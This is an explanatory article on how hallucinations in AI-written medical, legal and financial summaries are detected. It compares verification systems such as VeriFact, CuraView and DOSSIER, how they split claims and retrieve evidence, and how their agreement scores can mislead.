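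The 8% combines figures from two different models. Each model's own figures give about 12% for Gemma (0.202 × 0.58) and 9% for Gemini (0.234 × 0.40). The samples are also very small. With 10 real errors among 25 claims, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's share of real errors runs from about 23% to 59%, which would put its hallucination rate between 5% and 14%. And 29% is not a firm upper limit, because the researchers examined only failed claims, and the judge may have wrongly passed others.

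Taranukhin and Shwartz, who co-authored the benchmark, propose a more precise rule for law in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026). Under their rule, a claim has inferential support if it follows from the source through a stated legal step, such as a definition or an exception. If the source supports only a narrower claim, the support is partial.

They warn that a strict reading can reject legitimate inferences, but their main example shows how a natural inference can fail. Someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. They have 60 days because a federal agency is a party, but that exception is in the next part of the rule, after the general 30-day limit for civil cases. The general limit alone seems to support answering "yes". A judge that permits inference therefore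 has to look for exceptions as well as support.

### Metformin and diabetes

Suppose the toy chart did not list type 2 diabetes, but its medication line showed that the man had taken metformin for six years. A model writes, "He has diabetes."

Under AgenticSum's rule, the sentence is unsupported, or more precisely "not addressed", because the chart doesn't mention diabetes. Under the permissive rule of Vachhani and colleagues, the judge first looks for a direct statement or a synonym. Finding none, it checks whether a clinician would reasonably infer diabetes from the chart. Most would, so the verdict is "supported".

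Abridge, whose software drafts notes from recorded visits, gives a similar example in *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*. It considers diabetes a reasonable inference if the doctor and patient discuss continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a blood test for average sugar levels. Abridge requires that other explanations be highly unlikely and that most clinicians would confidently draw the same conclusion. The man's chart doesn't mention HbA1c, so it offers weaker evidence than Abridge's example.

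The inference that a patient taking metformin has diabetes is more reliable for some patients than for others. *Guidelines adherence in the treatment of patients*, a study from Quebec, identified 1,316 adults who had just started taking diabetes tablets. Only 34 (2.6%) were taking metformin without a diabetes diagnosis. In *Metformin exposure in first trimester of pregnancy*, registries of congenital anomalies recorded 168 cases in which the mother took metformin early in pregnancy. Only 86 of these mothers (51%) had diabetes. Others took it for infertility or for polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder.

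The man in the toy chart can't have polycystic ovary syndrome, but he could have prediabetes, in which blood sugar is high but below the level for diabetes. *Metformin Prescription Orders among Patients with Prediabetes in a National Network* found that 6.1% of patients with prediabetes at US community health centres received metformin within five years of diagnosis. Prediabetes is common, so that small share is still many people, but diabetes remains the best guess for him. For a pregnant woman with the same line in her chart, that guess would be right only about half the time, so a permissive judge has to consider who the patient is as well as what the drug treats.

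US health insurers face the same question when they count patients with diabetes. Under the strict rule in HEDIS's *Glycemic Status Assessment for Patients With Diabetes*, a national quality measure for 2024, a metformin prescription counts only if the patient also has a recorded diabetes diagnosis. A BlueCross guide to a statin-use measure also says that metformin alone does not identify a patient as diabetic, because the drug treats other conditions too.

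A better summary would read, "He has taken metformin for six years. The chart does not give the reason." Both sentences are accurate under either rule, and the next doctor would know to ask why he takes it.

### Which rule suits which text

The strongest argument for a strict rule is that readers can't tell an inferred statement from a documented one. An inferred diagnosis can then spread from note to note, like the mistaken penicillin allergy in the earlier example. A strict verdict is also easier to check, because a reviewer only has to find the line in the record that supports the statement. Permissive verdicts depend on clinical judgement, and clinicians often disagree about what a record implies.

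The strongest argument for a permissive rule is that a strict one penalises useful work. Vachhani and colleagues warn that developers who train models to satisfy a strict rule may get notes that repeat the patient's words but leave out the diagnosis. A strict rule also raises many false alarms, and a doctor who finds that most warnings are wrong may start to ignore them all.

A permissive rule is safest when the reader can check the inference. The doctor who signs a SOAP note was at the visit and knows whether they suspected an ulcer, so the rule suits the Assessment part of the note. Doses, allergies, test results and plans need a strict rule even there, because they record specific facts or decisions. A discharge summary often goes to a doctor who has never met the patient, so a strict rule is better for its diagnoses too, provided it accepts synonyms and brand names.

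Lawyers and investors also need both rules. A statement of what a court decided or what a company reported should pass a strict check. Legal advice and financial analysis also have to draw conclusions that the record doesn't state, because the client wants to know what the decision or the figures mean. For those conclusions, the detector could use a third label, "inferred", and show the passage and the assumption behind each one. In the metformin case, the doctor would see "diabetes (inferred from metformin)" and could ask the patient.

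## Splitting a hospital summary into claims and checking each one

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system for checking hospital summaries. The Stanford team released a preprint in January 2025 and published the study in NEJM AI that December. The system checks the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay.

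### From summary to score sheet

One of the preprint's examples is a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection. His doctors drained the ducts using ERCP, a procedure in which they pass a flexible camera down the throat. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote a six-sentence summary of his hospital stay. According to one sentence, he needed a breathing tube and drugs to raise his blood pressure because of worsening septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure that an infection can cause.

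VeriFact first cuts the summary into passages of up to about 100 words. The same Llama model then rewrites each passage as atomic claims. It is instructed to write short sentences with a subject, an object and a predicate that connects them, and to replace pronouns with names or descriptions so that each claim makes sense alone. The six sentences became 30 claims, one of which was "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock."

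The system also splits the patient's other notes in this way. It stores the results, called facts, in a database, along with the time and type of the note each came from.

For each claim, VeriFact searches the database once by comparing vectors, to find facts with a similar meaning, and once by looking for shared words. It merges the two lists and removes exact duplicates, which are common because doctors copy text from note to note. A second model, the reranker, then takes the claim together with each fact as input and ranks the facts by relevance, and up to 50 of the top facts go to the judge.

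The number of facts given to the judge affects VeriFact's agreement with clinicians more than any other setting. In one series of tests on atomic claims, agreement rose from 70.9% with five facts to 88.8% with 50. With 50 facts, searching only the current hospital stay instead of the whole record lowered agreement to 83.6%.

The judge is Llama again, with a different prompt. It first decides whether the facts address the claim at all. If they don't, the verdict is "Not Addressed". If they fully support the claim, the verdict is "Supported". Otherwise, the verdict is "Not Supported", which covers partly supported claims as well as contradicted ones. The judge also writes a short reason for each verdict.

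For the breathing tube, the search found nursing notes recording that the patient was "intubated for the procedure" and came off the tube soon after returning to intensive care. The judge marked the claim "Not Supported". A doctor could easily miss this error, because the man did have septic shock and a breathing tube, and only the "due to" linking them is wrong.

VeriFact then adds up the verdicts on a score sheet. Here it marked 27 claims "Supported" (90%), two "Not Supported" (7%) and one "Not Addressed" (3%). The "Not Addressed" claim was that the man had been vomiting when he arrived.

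The judge may interpret the record as well as match words. In one of the prompt's examples, a heart that pumps out only 23% of its blood per beat counts as support for "severe cardiac disease". AgenticSum's strict rule would reject that inference. Another example wrongly describes an HbA1c of 6.8% as normal, although 6.5% is the usual threshold for diabetes. Its verdict is still right, because 6.8% doesn't indicate "poorly controlled" diabetes, but its reasoning is a poor model for the judge.

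The order of the facts can change a verdict. In another case, the claim was that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of his methadone. The judge received the same seven facts three times. When the facts were sorted by relevance, it answered "Not Supported" and cited the doctors' suspicion of an infection. When they were sorted by time, it answered "Supported" because a nurse had recorded that he took the Ambien. That note shows that he took the pill but not that it caused the confusion.

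Chung and colleagues conclude that the judge was insensitive to the order of the facts. Their results support this for whole sentences but not for atomic claims, where the best setup reached 86.0% agreement with facts in order of relevance and 88.8% with dated facts in order of time, with non-overlapping confidence intervals.

### How clinicians judged the same statements

To test the system, the researchers chose 100 patients at random from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries, the one a doctor wrote at discharge and a new one by Llama. The researchers split every summary twice, once into sentences and once into atomic claims. This gave 13,290 statements in the preprint and 13,070 in the final dataset. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the final dataset.

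Three clinicians from a group of 25 judged each statement. They could search all of the patient's notes except the discharge summary, and they didn't know whether a doctor or a model had written the statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or roughly two and a half minutes per verdict. The majority verdict became the answer key. For 478 statements, all three chose different labels, so two more clinicians judged them. If those two disagreed, they settled on a label with a third clinician.

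Pairs of clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time on atomic claims from the model-written summaries, but almost all of that agreement was on supported claims. They agreed on 34.0% of the claims that at least one clinician had marked "Not Supported" and 31.1% of those that at least one had marked "Not Addressed".

These low figures are partly due to how the researchers selected the claims. A single "Not Supported" vote was enough to include a claim, and when the clinicians split two to one, exactly one of the three pairs agrees, or 33%. But if the clinicians had often been unanimous that a claim was "Not Supported", the figure would have been well above 33%. Across the whole dataset, 3,402 claims had at least one "Not Supported" vote, including the 478 with three different labels. Based on these numbers, all three clinicians chose "Not Supported" for only about 5 to 8% of the 3,402.

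Most of the error labels in the answer key therefore came from split votes. Some clinicians may have found a line in the record that others missed, and some may have accepted a looser inference. Experts also disagreed in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, where they judged single facts from summaries of cancer research. Their agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43, depending on the set of summaries, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The source for each fact was only a title and an abstract, so long records can't fully explain the disagreement.

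### What 93% agreement means

The preprint's best result was 92.7% agreement with the answer key. The published figure is 93.2%, against at most 88.5% between clinicians, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*. That makes VeriFact look better at the task than a doctor. The preprint's detailed results are less flattering:

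| Text and unit | Clinicians with each other (%) | VeriFact, three labels (%) | VeriFact, two labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, atomic claims | 88.5 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| Model-written, sentences | 84.7 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| Doctor-written, atomic claims | 73.3 | about 65 | 79.2 |
| Doctor-written, sentences | 66.6 | about 67 | 78.5 |

The last column merges "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed" into one label. Each VeriFact figure comes from the best of 72 settings tried on the same statements, which inflates the figure slightly.

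The headline comparison is between VeriFact's result for sentences and the clinicians' result for atomic claims. On atomic claims alone, the figures in the preprint are nearly equal, at 88.8% for VeriFact and 88.5% for the clinicians.

The two percentages also measure different things. VeriFact's is agreement with a majority verdict, while the clinicians' is agreement between two individuals who each make mistakes. If we ignore three-way splits, a clinician's average agreement with the majority is (1 + p) / 2, where p is the agreement between pairs. For p = 0.885, that is about 94%. This figure is biased in the clinicians' favour because each one's own vote counts towards the majority, but it removes most of VeriFact's apparent advantage.

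A more serious problem is that nearly all the claims were supported. Chung and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects agreement for chance:

AC1 = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With three labels, pₑ = ½ Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ), where πₖ is the share of votes for label k. For the clinicians' verdicts on model-written atomic claims, pₐ is 0.885 and AC1 is 0.88. Both values can hold only if pₑ is no more than about 0.08, so at least 90% of the votes must have gone to one label, which can only be "Supported".

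A program that marked every claim as "Supported" would therefore probably match the answer key about 90% of the time. VeriFact matched it 88.8% of the time, so it did no better by this measure, even though it found the error about the breathing tube.

The relevant figure is recall for unsupported claims, which medical papers call sensitivity. One of VeriFact's best setups never labelled a sentence from a model-written summary "Not Addressed", so it missed any that deserved that label. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) reports results for a different checker on the same dataset. About 8% of the claims used for development were "Not Supported". The checker identified individual "Not Supported" claims with a precision of about 0.29 and a recall of about 0.18.

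Of 1,000 such claims, 80 would be "Not Supported". The checker would find 14 of them, miss 66 and raise about 35 false alarms. It would still be right on 90% of the claims, but its balanced accuracy would be only about 57%.

Some newer tests guard against this. *Search Broadly, Seek Evidence on Both Sides, Decide Narrowly* (2026), which checks clinical events with the help of a graph of the patient's record, uses balanced accuracy as one of its main scores. It also always reports how often the system wrongly finds support alongside the share of supported claims the system recognises, because a system that never confirmed anything could otherwise look safe. Another remedy is a more even mix of claims. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of biomedical fact-checking, only 49% of the test claims are supported, so marking every claim as supported would be correct less than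 half the time.

### Contradicted or just missing

VeriFact identifies supported claims well, but it often confuses the two negative labels, and tends to use "Not Supported" where clinicians use "Not Addressed". For example, the summary for the man with the bile-duct infection mentions a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. VeriFact labelled this claim "Not Supported" on the grounds that the retrieved facts didn't mention cardiomyopathy, despite his many other heart problems, but that is a reason to label it "Not Addressed".

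The prompt may encourage this mistake because the judge must decide whether the facts "address" the claim, and facts about a man's heart disease do address its general subject. A judge that checks only the subject will treat a diagnosis missing from the facts as one they contradict. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* warns of the same error in biomedical fact-checking, where a model that mistakes missing evidence for contradiction will predict too many contradictions. The opposite error is to treat any text on the same subject as support.

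The confusion has little effect on the scores for model-written summaries, because Llama wrote them from the same notes that VeriFact searches. The doctors who wrote the original summaries had information that those notes lack. MIMIC-III contains notes from intensive care and reports on scans and heart tests, but no notes from ordinary wards or outpatient clinics and no record of what doctors discussed at the bedside. Many of the doctors' statements are therefore probably true but absent from the record. On atomic claims from the doctors' summaries, VeriFact's agreement with clinicians was about 65% with three labels and 79.2% with two.

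In a hospital, this problem would arise as soon as a doctor edited a generated draft. Chung and colleagues expect agreement to fall from 88.8% towards 79.2% as doctors add things they know from elsewhere, but the first figure is based on three labels and the second on two. With three labels for both, agreement would fall from 88.8% towards 65%.

Merging the labels improves the score but discards information that the doctor needs. A statement that the notes don't address may contain new information, such as vomiting that the patient first mentioned that morning, and the doctor may want to add it to the record.

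### Sentences or atomic claims

A simpler system would check each sentence as it stands, but this works badly for doctors' notes. In the doctor-written summaries, 19.8% of the sentences were not statements that could be true or false, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims. Some were instructions or questions, but most were vague or incomplete. One example in the researchers' prompts is "Found to be supratherapeutic", which means that a drug level was too high but doesn't name the drug. Llama usually turned such fragments into full statements, but a model that completes a fragment may fill it in incorrectly.

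A long sentence can contain claims that need different labels. The first sentence of the bile-duct summary contains nine claims, covering the man's age, diagnosis, symptoms and medical history. VeriFact marked seven as "Supported", one as "Not Supported" and one as "Not Addressed". Clinicians agreed more often on atomic claims than on sentences, by 3.8 points for model-written summaries and 6.7 points for doctor-written ones.

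In contrast, VeriFact did better on sentences than on atomic claims from model-written summaries, with 92.7% agreement against 88.8%. In the preprint, the facts always had the same form as the statements, so the judge checked sentences against 50 sentences and atomic claims against 50 atomic facts. Across the dataset, a sentence holds about 2.2 times as much information as an atomic claim. Because the judge had much more evidence when it checked sentences, the result doesn't show that sentences are the better unit.

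According to a blog's summary of the NEJM AI paper *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), whole sentences worked better as evidence than atomic facts. The researchers suspected that splitting the notes loses information or adds errors, because a sentence can keep a treatment, its reason and its result together. For the statements being checked, however, atomic claims gave a higher Matthews correlation, a score that is high only if a judge does well on every label. This second-hand account deserves some caution, but it suggests that splitting the summary and leaving the record in sentences is a sensible design.

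The published study also tested other judges, including models from the Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. According to the blog, using a judge with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion raised agreement by about 7 points, and having judges reason step by step before answering added another 4 to 5. These gains are at least as large as the difference between sentences and atomic claims in the preprint. Using several judges also addresses a weakness of the preprint, where Llama wrote the summaries, split them and judged its own work.

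Splitting also lets software correct one claim at a time. The system in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* splits a medical answer into atomic facts and searches for new evidence on each. It labels each fact true or false, then rewrites the false ones and checks them again, up to three times, before rewriting the whole answer. But it has no separate label for facts on which the search found nothing.

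### When splitting goes wrong

A splitter can create an error that was not in the text. One model-written summary listed four kinds of test, including a chest X-ray and an echocardiogram, and said that they showed no sign of three conditions, including orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye. Llama produced the claim "The transthoracic echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis." An echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart, so it can't rule out an eye infection. The summary's wording was loose, but a doctor would know which test went with which condition. A splitter that pairs every test with every condition would produce 12 claims from this sentence, and several would be nonsense.

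A splitter can also hide an error by dropping context. Llama attached "due to worsening septic shock" to both the blood-pressure drugs and the breathing tube, which let VeriFact find the mistake. If Llama had written only "The patient was intubated," the claim would have passed because the notes support it, and the error would not have been counted. Words such as "because", "after", "possibly" and "no longer" are easy to lose, and they often carry the medical meaning of the sentence.

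Finally, a splitter can skip part of the text altogether. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Fact Decomposition*, studied how often this happens. They gave 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems to four language models and asked each model to split the notes into separate facts. The results form a dataset called FactEHR. The models produced very different numbers of facts per sentence:

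| Type of note | GPT-4o | o1-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing note | 2.37 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 1.58 |
| Procedure note | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Progress note | 1.28 | 1.46 | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| Discharge summary | 1.30 | 1.55 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

On discharge summaries, o1-mini wrote 2.6 times as many facts as Llama 3 8B. A model that averaged less than one fact per sentence probably left things out. Llama 3 8B produced facts for only about 20% of the sentences in progress notes and discharge summaries. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

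Medical experts also reviewed a sample of 20 notes. They rated all of GPT-4o's facts as correct and 88% as atomic, but rated only 45% of Llama 3 8B's facts as correct. Even where accuracy was high, only one of 20 decompositions captured everything in the note. In one X-ray report, all four models left out the earlier X-ray that the radiologist had used for comparison.

The researchers also propose a way to test a splitter automatically. Let d be the original note, S its sentences and C the list of facts that the model extracted. Then:

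fact precision = (number of facts c in C for which d ⊨ c) / |C|

fact recall = (number of sentences s in S for which C ⊨ s) / |S|

Precision is low if the splitter invents facts, and recall is low if it leaves facts out. The researchers also use a weighted version of recall, in which a sentence with many facts counts for more than a short one. GPT-4o did the checking for both measures. On a sample of 1,036 expert-labelled pairs, it recognised entailment with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.96.

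If the splitter in a system like VeriFact skips a statement in the summary, the judge never checks it, so any error in it goes unnoticed. Skipping a line in the patient's notes can instead cause a false alarm, because the judge may lack the evidence for a correct statement. This may be one reason whole sentences worked better as evidence.

### How the unit changes the score

Systems of this kind usually reduce the verdicts to one number:

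score = supported claims / all claims

VeriFact marked 27 of the 30 claims in the bile-duct summary as "Supported", a score of 90%. If we count sentences instead, and accept a sentence only when all its claims are supported, the score falls to four of six, or 67%. The first sentence fails because of the claims about cardiomyopathy and vomiting, and the third because of the claim about the breathing tube.

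Long sentences generally lower the score. If each claim has an independent chance e of being unsupported, a sentence with k claims passes with probability (1 − e)ᵏ. The typical model-written summary in VeriFact-BHC has 28 atomic claims in eight sentences, or 3.5 per sentence. If e is 5%, 95% of claims and about 84% of sentences would pass. In practice the gap is usually smaller because errors tend to cluster, like the two in the first sentence of the bile-duct summary.

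Even "atomic" claims can be split in different ways, which changes the score. In the toy record, the correct aspirin dose is 75 mg once daily, but the generated summary says "He takes aspirin 300 mg once daily." As a single claim, that sentence scores 0%. Another splitter might divide it into three claims: he takes aspirin, each dose is 300 mg, and he takes it once a day. Two of those are correct, so the sentence scores 67%, although the patient could still receive four times his dose.

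The score also gives every claim the same weight. In the bile-duct summary, a wrong reason for a breathing tube lowers the score as much as an unconfirmed report of vomiting. A model could raise its score by adding statements that are easy to support, such as the patient's age or the date of admission.

Comparing two models is therefore fair only if the same splitter processes both models' texts. Even then, a model that writes long lists may produce more claims than one that writes plainly. The strict test, which fails a whole answer if any claim is unsupported, depends less on the splitter. The bile-duct summary, for example, fails whether we count sentences or claims.

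Chung and colleagues suggest that software could use the score to accept a draft or send it back for revision before a doctor sees it. Suppose a hospital requires a score of 95%, and a draft contains one unsupported claim. If the splitter divides the draft into ten claims, the score is 90% and the software sends it back. Another splitter might divide the same draft into 26 claims, a difference as large as the one in FactEHR. The score would then be 96%, and the software would accept the draft with the error in it.

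## Finding the evidence in long and structured records

If a search misses the line "History: hypertension" in the toy chart, the correct sentence about high blood pressure looks unsupported. One line is enough to show that a record supports or contradicts a claim, but "not addressed" describes the whole record, so that label is only as reliable as the search.

Even a good search leads to many wrong "not addressed" labels, because most claims are supported. Suppose a record supports 96 of 100 claims and doesn't address the other four. If the search finds the evidence for 95% of the supported claims, it will find nothing for about five of them. The detector will then label about nine claims "not addressed", and more than half of those labels will be wrong.

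*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measures how missing evidence affects a language-model judge, using RAGTruth, a collection of generated answers in which people had marked the errors. Removing the few source sentences closest to each claim, while leaving the rest, nearly tripled the judge's false alarms. A wrong source also caused more false alarms than no source. On answers without errors, the judge raised 7.5 false alarms per answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source and 20.9 with a source that belonged to a different answer.

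VeriFact deals with this by giving its judge up to 50 retrieved facts per claim. Other systems organise the record as a graph, query its tables, or read the whole record instead of searching it.

### A graph of one patient

The evidence for a sentence is often scattered. A prescription may be in one table, the patient's allergy in another, and the blood test that led doctors to stop the drug in a third. A search for similar text can find one of these and miss the others. *CuraView* (Ye, Kong and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns each patient's record into a knowledge graph, a network in which nodes stand for things and links stand for the relations between them.

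The graph has nine types of node: patient, diagnosis, medication, laboratory test, laboratory result, vital sign, symptom, procedure and department. Six of the ten types of link describe the patient: "has diagnosis", "prescribed", "shows" (a symptom), "underwent" (a procedure), "has vital sign" and "treated in" (a department). The other four are "tested by", "result of", "indicates" and "contraindicated with".

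A language model extracts the nodes and links. At first, it produced 240 nodes for one patient, in seven disconnected pieces, including three nodes for the patient. It also made a separate node for each item in a blood count. The researchers rewrote the instructions to require a single patient node, one name per concept (so that "T2DM" and "type 2 diabetes mellitus" share a node) and one node per panel of tests. The new instructions produced 58 nodes in one connected graph. The graph needs to be connected because a search that starts in one piece can't follow links into another.

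To check a sentence, CuraView finds the 20 nodes most similar to it and adds their immediate neighbours, along with summaries of related clusters. A language model reads this evidence and gives the sentence one of four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Explicit support | The record lists the diagnosis |
| E2 | Indirect support | "Has diabetes", when the record shows only long-term metformin |
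| E3 | No support | An invented appendectomy |
| E4 | Contradiction | Aspirin 325 mg, when the record says 81 mg |

If s is the sentence, C the retrieved evidence and τ a threshold for support, the grading function is:

- g(s, C) = E4 if C conflicts with s
- g(s, C) = E3 if there is no conflict and support(s, C) < τ
- g(s, C) = E2 if support(s, C) ≥ τ but the support is indirect
- g(s, C) = E1 if support(s, C) ≥ τ and the support is explicit

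The metformin inference has its own label, E2, so a hospital can decide whether to accept it. E3 doesn't show that the whole record lacks support for a sentence, because C contains only what the search returned. CuraView labelled a correct sentence about intravenous fluids E3 because the procedure records didn't list them, although the discharge instructions implied the treatment.

The researchers tested the system on 1,103 sentences from the hospital courses of 50 patients. A language model had injected errors into some of the sentences, for example by changing pneumonia to tuberculosis. CuraView's best judge was Qwen3-14B, an open model that the researchers had fine-tuned on errors from the same generator as the test errors. It found 90.9% of the contradictions with a precision of 76.5%, for an F1 of 0.831. Two baselines without a graph reached 0.639 and 0.631. One retrieved passages of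 text, and the other generated questions from each sentence and compared the answers.

That comparison changes several things at once. The baselines used a different judge, Qwen3-Plus, without fine-tuning, and their scores cover more than contradictions. The paper's other results allow a fairer comparison:

| Evidence | Judge | Errors counted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | E4 | 0.831 |
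| Graph | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | E3 and E4 | 0.823 |
| Graph | Qwen3-14B, not fine-tuned | E3 and E4 | 0.777 |
| Graph | Qwen3-Plus | E3 and E4 | 0.658 |
| Retrieved passages | Qwen3-Plus | All inconsistencies | 0.639 |

With Qwen3-Plus as the judge in both cases, the graph is ahead by only 0.019, and differences in the prompts may explain even that. Most of CuraView's lead comes from the choice and training of the judge.

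Ye and colleagues raised F1 from 0.553 to 0.791 by rewriting the instructions for extracting the graph. This shows that a fragmented graph does harm compared with a better one. They also conclude that the graph is indispensable, but they didn't test this by running the same system without a graph.

The detector did worst on invented facts, with an F1 of 0.111. To score, it probably had to name the right type of error as well as notice it, since the scores for single types are all well below the overall score. The weakness still matters, because CuraView labelled 38 of the 45 sentences it flagged in 25 summaries by Meditron-7B, a medical model, as inventions. No doctor checked those flags. Detecting inventions also depends most on a thorough search, because no line in the record contradicts them.

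### Turning a claim into a database query

Much of a hospital record is already in tables of drugs, vital signs and test results. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) checks claims against these tables without showing any patient data to a language model.

DOSSIER can check a claim such as "patient was given a vasodilator at least twice" (a vasodilator is a drug that widens blood vessels). It first tags the medical terms with codes from a standard vocabulary, so that "blood thinner" and "anticoagulant" get the same code. A language model then uses the claim, the codes and the tables' column headings to write a query in SQL, the usual language for databases. It also gives the number of matching rows that would make the claim true, which here is two or more.

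The hospital's own computer runs the query. It searches the patient's tables together with a collection of general medical facts, such as that nitroprusside is a vasodilator. If the number of rows is in the stated range, the claim is true. If there are rows but the number is outside the range, the claim is false. If there are none, the answer is "not enough information". The rows are the evidence, and a doctor can read them without knowing SQL.

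These rules treat the table as complete when it records one dose, which makes the example claim false, but as possibly incomplete when it records none, which leaves the question open. A query that fails to run also produces "not enough information", so a software fault looks the same as a record with no relevant entry. A wrong dose can produce the same result if the query is too narrow. For "He takes aspirin 300 mg once daily", a query for aspirin at 300 mg finds nothing in the toy chart, while a query for all aspirin finds the 75 mg dose that contradicts the claim.

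The researchers generated 4,250 claims from 20 templates and tested them on 100 hospital admissions. With Claude 2, a model from 2023, accuracy ranged from 68.9% to 84.2%, depending on how many tables a claim involved and whether it needed general medical facts. The correct answer for half of the claims was "not enough information", so a system that always gave that answer, as one of the baselines almost did, would score about 50%.

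The codes and general facts helped most on claims that needed them. They raised accuracy from 55.0% to 75.1% on the hardest claims, but lowered it from 82.6% to 74.7% on claims that used two tables but no outside knowledge.

The researchers also traced the causes of 50 errors. In 34% of them, the taggers had missed a term, for instance by tagging "Penicillin-containing product" as an allergy to penicillin. Another 22% were logical errors, such as a query that selected heart rates of 142 and above when the claim was about rates below 142. In 14%, the model chose the wrong code from the list. Rewording the claims lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 73.8%, which is a concern for generated summaries because they don't follow templates. Current models write much better code than Claude 2, so logical errors should now be rarer, but a better query can't correct for a missing or wrong code.

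DOSSIER also can't read free-text notes. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared notes by hospital staff with the tables for the same stay. Annotators found that the tables did not support 1,456 of 3,497 items in discharge summaries (42%), and about 16% of those in doctors' and nurses' notes. These figures include both items that conflicted with the tables and items missing from them, so they are not error rates. But a detector that searched only the tables would reject many statements that staff had made.

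Their system, EHR-INSPECTOR, replaces the single query with a series of searches. A language model looks up the names an item might appear under, fetches its values for a chosen period, and can search again if the result is unclear. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and lenient marking, it correctly classified 77% of the items in discharge summaries. CheckEHR, an earlier system that writes SQL queries, correctly classified 49% with the same model. In samples of 100 errors from each of four models, the most common cause for every model was stopping the search too early.

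### Reading the whole document

A judge that can read the whole record doesn't need a separate search for evidence. Input limits are usually given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Small detectors can often read only about 8,000 tokens, while contracts run to 15,000–30,000 and clinical trial reports to 20,000–50,000, according to *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026). Company filings can exceed 100,000, and *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on long financial documents.

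Liu and colleagues extended a small detector's input limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. They tested it on 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports that averaged 17,500 tokens. Half of the answers contained injected errors. The longer limit raised recall from 0.06 to 0.55. The 8,000-token detector cut off part of the input in 95% of cases and accepted nearly everything as supported. Missing evidence can therefore make a detector overlook errors or raise false alarms, depending on how it treats statements for which it finds no evidence.

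The extended detector still missed almost half of the errors. In a separate test, its underlying model could reliably use information up to about 2,000 tokens away but did poorly beyond 4,000, so the detector may accept a long document without using all of it. The experiment also compared reading the full document only with cutting it short. It didn't test a good search for the relevant passages, which might have done as well or better.

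Large models also have trouble with long inputs. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave five open models a claim and its evidence, surrounded by unrelated text about llamas. They varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and moved the evidence through 11 positions. Accuracy generally fell as the input grew, and was lower when the evidence was away from the beginning and end. In the most striking case, Llama 3.1 70B judged 83% of climate claims correctly with no evidence, but 44% when the evidence was four-fifths of the way through 8,000 tokens of text.

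Some models are much less sensitive. Qwen3-32B was fairly stable in the same study, and in *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found stated facts almost perfectly wherever they appeared in the input. But in that paper, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on questions that required inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle of the input. When told not to make things up, GPT-5 mini began to fail systematically on facts in the middle and later parts of very long inputs. Strict instructions to a judge model could cause similar failures. All of these models are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, so a hospital would need to repeat such tests on the model it plans to use.

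The judge may not need much text if the search is good. When Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak gave their judge only the three source sentences nearest each claim, 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its recall but raised about 11% more false alarms. Hiding the right source among up to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only 2 to 5 points. However, the longest document in RAGTruth has 2,632 tokens, and finding three sentences in a few pages is far easier than finding them in a chart of several hundred pages. On summaries of long documents, giving their judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

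### Wrong facts in a graph of company filings

A system can also give the judge both the original page and facts from a graph. In *FinReflectKG – HalluBench*, Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested whether this helps. They used a language model to extract facts from the annual filings of large US companies as triplets, each containing two things and the relation between them. One triplet records that Procter & Gamble "guides on" 4% for the 2024 financial year. They did not correct the triplets by hand, because they wanted to keep the errors such software makes in practice.

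Detectors then checked 755 answers about the filings, once with the page alone and once with the page and its triplets. The scores below are Matthews correlations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Detector | Page only | Page and triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 0.505 | 0.205 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.493 | 0.159 |
| Vectara's trained classifier | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| Similarity of vectors (Qwen) | 0.317 | 0.288 |

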